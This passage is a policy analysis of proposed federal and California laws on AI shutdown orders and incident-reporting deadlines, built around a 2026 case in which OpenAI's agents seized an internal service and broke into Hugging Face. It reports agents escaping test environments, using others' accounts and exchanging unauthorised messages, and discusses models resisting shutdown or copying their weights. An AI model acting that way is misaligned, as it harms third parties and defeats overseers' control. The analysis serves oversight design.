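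A combination of the two seems best. An agency could order an immediate stop on reasonable evidence, and the order would lapse after perhaps a week unless a judge extended it. Customers would then lose service for days rather than months if the order was a mistake, and the agency could act in a real emergency without waiting for a hearing. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, but 45 days is too long for an order based on a preliminary determination.

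### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. That draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Supporters wanted one national standard. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that could leave the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

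Unions and safety groups objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that states had served as a backstop while Congress stalled. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall as written.

The July bill was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law the clause was aimed at, so it may have covered existing laws despite the word "new". State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the federal reports and enforce the penalties. A state might still have been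 able to impose a shutdown duty, which is outside the three areas, but not a shorter reporting deadline.

For incident reporting, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weak so far, because a developer can send the same short report to all three states. Replacing their laws with the July bill would have broadened what companies must report. But states could no longer have responded if Commerce later enforced the law poorly or a new kind of incident appeared.

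By November the debate had shifted toward letting states keep stronger laws. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Trahan's revised outline would set a federal minimum and generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective. The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would still override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

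Under a federal minimum, it can be hard to decide whether state or federal law is more protective. New York allows only 72 hours for reporting but requires injury before a theft of model weights becomes reportable. A federal law might allow 15 days and require no injury, and a developer could reasonably ask which law it has to follow. Congress could avoid this dispute by having each requirement compared separately, so that the federal law's wider definition and New York's shorter deadline would both apply.

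### Whether Congress will act

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists at least 11 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will have more influence by then, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

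Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December he had not formally joined Trahan's revised version, although she said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, was therefore the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties.

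Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so with 56 Democrats, a bill would need the support of at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

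Trump's position is hard to predict. He called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and signed the voluntary accord later that month. By then, his officials had ordered restrictions on two models. He may find it easier to accept a bill that gives the executive branch clear authority to order such restrictions than one that requires it to ask a judge. But the first kind of bill would also give the next president that power.

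## California's plan for shutdown orders and a 48-hour deadline, November 2026

Two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked state officials how a version of its shutdown duty could become law. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on changes including a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report. Newsom was responding to growing public alarm after the summer's break-ins, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

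The agency responded with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The agency consulted the state's emergency office, Cal OES, and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The report recommends a shutdown duty for developers, a state power to order a shutdown, and a 48-hour deadline for most incident reports. It also recommends state safety standards and a power to limit how far companies use AI to develop more AI. All of these measures would require legislation.

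### Proving that a model can be stopped

Under the plan, each large developer would write a containment protocol, a set of procedures for shutting down its models if they become dangerous. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would have to coordinate the protocol with their cloud providers, and that it would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access.

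SB 1047 also covered training, but it did not mention agents separately or clearly include a model served by a cloud partner. Both omissions would have mattered in 2026. Anthropic needed Amazon to withdraw its models from Bedrock in June. OpenAI's agents got into other companies' accounts, and stopping the model does not cancel a stolen password. A protocol agreed in advance could specify whom to call at the cloud provider and how quickly it must act.

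An independent body would have to check that the shutdown protocol works. According to the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would need "verified" protocols. The closest equivalent in SB 1047 was a yearly audit of compliance. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, says developers would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get hold of the shutdown controls.

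Someone who stole the shutdown controls could cut off every customer at once, so a developer has reason to protect them with extra approvals. But each approval delays a real shutdown. If two managers must confirm an order and one is on a flight, a shutdown that would otherwise take minutes could take hours. A test should therefore measure how long the whole process, including approvals, takes at night.

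Wiblin says the company would have the burden of proving compliance, and a court could bar it from developing any further models until it did. If that applied to the shutdown duty, a developer that could not show a working switch might have to stop training. This would probably worry a large company more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

The plan depends on having enough good testers, and California does not have them yet. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models for safety. The governor's order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants, so certified bodies are unlikely to test any shutdown protocols before the middle of that year. Wiblin adds that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth.

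Testers may also be reluctant to fail a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The plan suggests that lawmakers consider having state officials assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. It would also let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. Having the state assign auditors seems the better protection, because it removes the reason for the pressure, while a regulator would have trouble proving that an auditor had been too lenient.

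### How a state order would work

The developer would be primarily responsible for containing a dangerous model, and the state could step in only in exceptional cases. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu, lists several conditions on the state's power. A bill would have to settle the questions in the right-hand column.

| Step | What the plan proposes | What a bill would have to settle |
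|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control | Whether a single engineer's account or a few logs could be enough |
| The developer's response | The developer cannot or will not act | How long the state must wait, and what counts as acting |
| Choice of measure | The least restrictive one that removes the threat | Who judges whether a milder step would work |
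| Effect | The order applies at once, even if the developer challenges it | How quickly a cloud partner must carry it out |
| Court review | The developer can contest the order and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily | How soon a judge must hear the case |
| Lifting the order | The state withdraws it once the imminent danger has passed | What proof the developer must supply |
| Afterwards | Cal OES investigates, draws lessons and updates its safety guidance | Whether it must publish its findings |

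The plan requires evidence of either a catastrophic risk or a "serious risk" of losing control, and the second could cover much more than the first. SB 53 sets a minimum of deaths, injuries or damage for a catastrophic risk, but the plan's wording sets no such minimum for the second. It might cover an agent that had broken into one company and was still running, which would not meet the federal FRONTIER Act's threshold for an emergency order. A bill could narrow it by requiring that the agent be able to cause serious harm outside the company.

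Accounts of the second condition differ slightly. CalMatters says the power applies when companies refuse to contain a system, while Al Bayan also includes companies that are unable to. The difference matters because an order to a developer that has lost control of its systems would achieve little. The state would also need to be able to give the order to the cloud provider or data centre.

A harder case is a developer that acts, but not well enough. OpenAI responded to its agents' takeover of an internal service in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within three days. An official watching at the time could not easily have claimed that OpenAI was failing to act. We think the test should be whether the developer's response is likely to contain the danger, since a company can always point to something it has done.

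The requirement to choose the least restrictive measure would make orders easier to obey and to defend. If an agent is probing hospital networks from one customer's account, the state could order the developer to suspend that account. If agents are probing them from hundreds of accounts, it could order the developer to cut off the model's web access. Al Bayan reports that a full shutdown would be the last resort.

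Because an order would take effect immediately, customers would lose service after a mistaken order until a court intervened. Letting the model run until a judge ruled would leave the public exposed in the meantime. California's choice is right for a real emergency, but it makes the company responsible for going to court. It would be fair to require the state to bring its evidence to a judge within a few days, whether or not the company asks.

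The investigation afterwards is a good addition. After the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models, neither the company nor the federal government published an audit, so officials elsewhere learned little about what had gone wrong or what had worked. But if Cal OES also helped decide on the order, it would be reviewing its own judgment, so someone else should check whether the order was justified.

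### Copies on outside servers

The plan acknowledges that it would be difficult to disable models already running on independent outside servers, according to Al Bayan. The same limit narrowed SB 1047 in 2024, since a developer cannot switch off a private installation or a downloaded copy.

Testing can help prevent one route to that situation. If evaluators find that a model can copy its weights out of secure storage, the developer can fix the security flaw before any copy exists. Testing doesn't help with copies that the developer released on purpose. The state would have to find each operator of those copies and order it to stop, and an operator abroad could ignore the order. For open-weight models, the plan therefore has to rely more on its other safeguards, chiefly the standards and tests that apply before release.

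The admission also affects when officials should use the power. An early order restricting a hosted model might prevent an agent from setting up copies elsewhere, but officials would have to act on weaker evidence, and the plan's standard is compelling evidence. By the time they can meet that standard, there may already be copies that a shutdown order wouldn't reach.

### Reactions and the route into law

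Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, called the plan a starting point. In a statement collected in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), he promised to work with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap on AI that develops AI. Becerra appears to support both the shutdown and incident-reporting duties, whereas Newsom never supported SB 1047.

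Developers have been more guarded. CalMatters reports that Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see progress on issues such as independent evaluation. His statement did not endorse the shutdown power, which would let California do what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. The proposed power has more safeguards than the June order did, including a standard of evidence and a condition for lifting the order. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues more generally that governments should enact safety and security requirements and learn from incidents involving agents.

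The governor's office gathered only favourable reactions, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition a bill would face. The most useful reaction comes from Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, because he had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly". He instead found it helpful on how emergency powers should work. He also liked the reporting proposals on a quick first read, but warned that much depends on the exact legal text.

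Most criticism has come from people who wanted the plan to go further. The auditing nonprofit AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, arguing that AI development would continue regardless of the legislative calendar. CalMatters notes that the plan covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children.

A legal challenge could damage the plan more than any of these objections. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the law restricts free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process. Limiting a shutdown to users in California would not fully solve the border problem, because an agent in Oregon could still attack a company in California. Prompt court review and the least-restrictive rule should help with the due-process argument.

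Legislators return on 7 December, but the plan may take time to become binding. Wiblin describes three routes.

| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house | The day the governor signs it |
| Bill passed in a special session | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

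Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency bill is possible, but a few defections could defeat it. That would give members with doubts leverage to weaken the shutdown power. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and will not be there to manage the bill.

### From 15 days to 48 hours

Al Bayan reports that the plan would cut California's 15-day reporting window to 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. The 48-hour window would be shorter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

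In the announcement, the Governor of California justifies the urgency by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. According to the September order, some of the hacking went undetected for months. These are good reasons to want more reports sooner, but they do not explain why 48 hours is better than 72. A shorter deadline also cannot help with an incident that nobody has detected.

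The wider definition is probably a more important change than the shorter deadline, which by itself would only get Cal OES the same few reports 13 days earlier. According to Wiblin, a developer would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The Los Angeles Times gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what the expanded rule is meant to cover.

California would also have to decide when the 48 hours start. If it keeps the word "discovering" and a company counts from its own formal confirmation, the deadline could fall after New York's 72-hour one. Starting the count at reasonable belief alone, as Illinois does, would avoid this.

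### The Hugging Face break-in under five deadlines

The break-in shows how much each choice matters. We assume here that the agents' conduct was reportable and treat it as a single, continuing incident. OpenAI has not published exact hours for every event, so we give the deadlines in whole days.

"First suspicion" could mean either of two dates. On Sunday 5 July, OpenAI's security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The agents had not yet entered Hugging Face, but this was clear evidence that they were acting outside their permitted limits. A further alert came on Sunday 19 July and led the company, on Monday 20 July, to connect its agents to the break-in.

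| Window | From the takeover, 5 July | From the later alert, 19 July | From confirmation, 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| 48 hours | 7 July | 21 July | 22 July |
| 72 hours | 8 July | 22 July | 23 July |
| 7 days | 12 July | 26 July | 27 July |
| 15 days | 20 July | 3 August | 4 August |

The longest deadline in the first column, 15 days from the takeover, falls a day before the shortest in the last column, 24 hours from confirmation.

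The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. A notice could have arrived before then only if the reporting deadline had been counted from 5 July, and the length of that deadline would then have determined what officials could do with the notice.

| Notice due | What was happening | What an authority could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July (24 hours) | OpenAI had not yet restarted its hacking tests | Asked for proof that the new controls would have stopped the takeover, before the tests resumed |
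| 7 July (48 hours) | OpenAI restarted the tests | Asked the company to pause them until it had that proof |
| 8 July (72 hours) | The agents got back onto the internet | Asked for a pause, with three days left before the break-in |
| 12 July (7 days) | The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Helped Hugging Face identify the source, if it had also heard from Hugging Face |
| 20 July (15 days) | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Asked for records, but no longer prevented anything |

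The 24-hour notice would have been the most useful by a narrow margin, but also the hardest to write. 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and the people handling the takeover did not know that another team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages in May. Their notice might have contained little more than the date and the name of the service.

Extending the deadline from 48 to 72 hours would have made far less difference than extending it from 72 hours to seven days. The 48-hour and 72-hour deadlines both fell after OpenAI could have restarted the tests and before the break-in. By 12 July, a pause could have shortened the intrusion but not prevented it. This is only one case, and if the agents had broken in as soon as they got back online on 8 July, the 72-hour notice might also have been too late.

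In all these cases the authority would have had to ask questions, because its proposed power to give orders would probably not have applied. OpenAI was responding to the takeover, and an official would have struggled to find compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe in a report about one internal service. Still, a question is harder to ignore when it comes from a regulator that has that power. A 48-hour deadline also calls for staff at Cal OES who can read a notice on the day it arrives and know what to ask.

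Notices with deadlines counted from 19 or 20 July would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion itself and heard from OpenAI on 20 July. They could have helped others, because OpenAI did not disclose until about 28 July that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. An authority that received a report on 21, 22 or 23 July could have asked about other victims up to a week before that disclosure. A report on 27 July would have given it a day's lead, and a report on 4 August would have arrived after the disclosure.

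Cal OES could also have used the same early reports to warn other developers. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July served as that warning, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. If OpenAI had kept the incident private, a confidential report within 48 hours would have let Cal OES warn other developers on 22 July, provided the new law allowed it. Under a 15-day deadline, Anthropic might not have started its search until August.

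Reports of earlier incidents could have changed how officials read the July notice. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two that came to light later: a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. If the company had recognised both at the time and been required to report them, the takeover of 5 July would have been the third notice in about six weeks, and an official would have had much better grounds for asking OpenAI to keep its tests switched off.
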